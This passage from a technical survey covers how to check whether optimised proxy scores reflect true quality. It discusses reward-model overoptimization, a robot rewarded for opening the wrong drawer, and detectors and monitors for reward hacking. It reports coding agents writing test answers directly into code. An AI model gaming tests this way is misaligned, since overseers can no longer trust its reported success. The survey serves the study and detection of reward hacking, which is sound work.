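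Results against simulated truth may also not carry over to real data, because simulations are usually simpler. Many deblurring tests, for example, leave out camera rotation. The simulation and the method can also share an assumption. If a shading program builds its fields from polynomials and the planted test fields are polynomials too, the program will look better than it would on a real scanner. Testing on a few real cases with measured truth is the best protection against this.

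### How many outputs to label

The most direct check is to have people label a random sample of outputs. If a share p of all outputs are failures, the chance that n random outputs include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Outputs checked, with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
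|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

When a sample of n contains no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, or about 3 per cent for a sample of 100. If the true rate were above 3 per cent, fewer than one in twenty samples of 100 would contain no failures. A single failure in 100 raises the bound to about 4.7 per cent.

A sample with no failures is weak evidence against rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is a failure, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 90 per cent of the time. The result applies only to the set of outputs that was sampled, and further training can change the failure rate. Anyone who will use only the highest-scoring outputs should sample from those, since they are the most likely to be gamed.

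The errors a manual check can find also depend on whether the sample comes from the flagged outputs or the rest. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 flagged submissions for each of two kinds of hack, and all 400 were genuine hacks. By the formula, at most about 1.5 per cent of the flags for either kind are false, but the check can't detect hacks that the rule missed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures, so it can find wrongly failed runs but not wrongly passed ones.

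### How true quality rises and then falls

Plotting the proxy against true quality shows when optimisation starts to do harm, but this requires measuring true quality at many points, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the preferred reply in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels to serve as proxies. They optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

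They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection, which generates n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R, measured from the original model's average, follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

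reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation works against it. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n selection gives these results:

| Replies to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

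The proxy score increases with each row of the table. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data raised gold scores and made them decline less, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not reach its peak gold score sooner. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning had to move much further from the original model than best-of-n did, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other.

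If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for the proxy would still raise the gold score, though more slowly. Because the gold score fell instead, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces replies unlike those the proxy was trained on.

They acknowledge that these results may not transfer to human judgement. The gold model and the proxies are similar networks and may share mistakes, in which case the experiment would understate the damage.

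### When success and failure rise together

Measuring true quality with a single success rate can also mislead. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that scores camera images of the attempt. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2 per cent, but the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1 per cent. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the share of wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6.

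The trained programs then controlled a real robot for 120 attempts per reward. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of attempts with programs trained using Robometer and in 10.0 per cent with programs trained on the simulator's record.

Robometer had passed the usual accuracy check, scoring a random success above a random failure 85 per cent of the time. But it scored a success above an attempt involving the wrong drawer only 54 per cent of the time. This weakness doesn't show in the overall figure because most failures achieve very little and are easy to recognise.

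The KL-penalised objective from the section on self-rewarding language models explains why both outcomes became more common. Its optimum multiplies the probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When optimisation is gentle, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for the attempts it can replace. Robometer's averages were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts and 0.32 overall, so both displaced the low-scoring failures. Wrong-drawer attempts could become more common without scoring higher than successes, and scoring the correct answer under the proxy would not have revealed the danger.

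Luo and colleagues turned this into a check to run before training:

1. Run the starting policy and collect its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, the specific failure of concern or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward model if the specific failure scores above the average of the attempts it competes with.

The check took 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. In one of three arrangements of a block-stacking task, it predicted that training would increase stacking of the wrong block, which then rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. But because the check needs labels, it can only test for failures that someone has already thought of.

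### Why the check has to stay outside the objective

A high value on a measure is weak evidence of quality if an optimiser raised that measure directly, because the optimiser would have raised it whether or not quality improved. *A three-step, “brute-force” approach toward optimized affine spatial normalization* reports tissue overlap as well as the similarity measure that its program optimises, to avoid the charge of circularity.

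A measure with a different formula is not always an independent check. Tissue overlap and image similarity both depend largely on brightness, which is why the rank-matching tool scored well on both. A good check uses information the optimiser did not have, such as landmarks or hidden tests.

A test for gaming stops being an independent check once it is added to the training objective. Suppose 1,000 of a model's 10,000 outputs are gamed, and a test catches 900 of them. If developers only count the flagged outputs, they learn that the model has a serious problem. If they penalise those outputs in training, the model stops producing the 900, but the penalty does not apply to the other 100. The test then flags nothing, and its detection rate has fallen from 90 per cent to zero. Further training may make the undetected kind more common.

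Adding the test to training can still be worthwhile because it removes many bad outputs, but the developers then need a new test that they keep out of training. Repeatedly using the same test to choose between models weakens it in the same way, but more slowly.

### Wrong references and misled raters

A comparison with ground truth can mislead if the reference is faulty. In nine of the EvilGenie problems, the tests accept only one of several valid answers or break the rules of the problem. A correct program can fail these tests, and the faults may also encourage cheating. OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers directly into its code on four of the nine faulty problems and one of the 145 sound ones, and Claude Code did so on three of each. It is therefore worth checking some disagreements between a proxy and a reference by hand before concluding that the proxy is wrong.

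Human raters can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues note that people may choose outputs that only appear to do what they want, and cite an earlier robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More ratings do not help if every rater sees the same misleading view, but a second camera angle would.

Raters are more reliable when they have something specific to measure, but the data do not always allow it. Landmarks are hard to place in ultrasound scans of a fetal brain, so *Registration of 3D fetal neurosonography and MRI* outlined four small regions and measured their overlap.

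### Detecting reward hacking

Much of the research since 2025 is on automating the search for gaming. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors for games, simulated robots and similar tasks. On 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, the system found 81.7 per cent of the hacks, and 78.4 per cent of its flags were correct. Some of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true one, so they need ground truth. For another 13,091 episodes, the researchers treated agreement between at least three detectors as the label. They recognised that this was circular and reported no accuracy for those episodes.

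For language models, the usual detector is another language model that reads a record of the work. Gabor and colleagues tried this on 308 submissions from two coding agents. On the sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known hack. But only 12 hacks were known, and there may have been others because people mainly reviewed submissions that an automated detector had flagged.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced a harder test called TRACE, with 517 longer transcripts, 249 of them clean. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45 per cent when it read transcripts one at a time and 63 per cent when it could compare several. These are F1 scores averaged over the hacked and clean classes, not the percentage of hacks the model found.

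*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 5,021 examples from six datasets, including TRACE. Tool-use transcripts come from the TRACE and MALT datasets. The first column gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hack receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean example.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Accuracy, tool-use transcripts | Accuracy, other examples |
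|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (without MALT) | 0.960 | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

More capable models exist, so these figures are not an upper limit. Four of the five models with complete results did much worse on the tool-use transcripts, which most resemble the work of deployed agents. Quan and colleagues caution that these transcripts also differ from the others in length, task and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause of the drop.

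When hacks are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 transcripts contain a hack, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 2.2 per cent. It will flag 90 hacks and 218 clean transcripts, so about seven in ten flags will be wrong. At GPT-5 Nano's false-alarm rate, almost 3,500 clean transcripts would be flagged.

Training a detector on known hacks may not help it detect new ones. Quan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. AUROC improved on five of the six held-out datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on the other.

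Finding where a hack occurs is harder than noticing that there is one. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a test in which monitors had to find hacking commands planted in 169 transcripts. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, had an F1 of 64.9 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol found 68.6 per cent of the planted commands, but about 45 per cent of its flags were wrong.

*hacktrace* (2026) tries to detect hacks while a model is still writing code. On tasks with editable tests, one version had an AUROC of 0.962, compared with 0.672 for a Qwen model prompted as a monitor. But a simple word-frequency classifier reached 0.946, so most of these hacks were recognisable from their wording. On a small subset of solutions that passed the tests, the simple classifier fell to 0.703, while hacktrace scored 0.953.

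### Which tests expose which failures

In the table, "did" means a published experiment exposed the failure with this test, and "would" means the test should expose it, given how the failure works. "May" means the result depends on the details, "no" means the test would miss the failure, and a dash means the test does not apply. Swapping the inputs would miss four of the eight failures, because the bad outputs in those four still vary with the input. Only the last two columns cover every case, and both require correct answers.

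| Case and failure | Null baseline | Swapped inputs | What was removed | Pressure and second measure | Truth under the proxy | Planted distortion | Proxy against truth | Labelled sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shading and speckle: real detail smoothed away | would | no | did | would | would | did | would | would |
| Deblurring: blurred photograph returned | did | no | would | may | did | did | would | would |
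| Image alignment: pixels matched by brightness | did | no | no | would | would | did | would | did |
| Motion: events gathered at one point | may | would | – | would | did | would | would | did |
| Representations: same vector for every image | would | did | – | did | – | – | did | did |
| Finding what a model holds true: another feature found | would | no | – | may | no | did | would | did |
| Self-rewarding models: same answer to every problem | would | would | – | did | would | may | did | did |
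| Learned quality scores: artefacts or a fixed reply | did | may | may | did | did | would | did | did |
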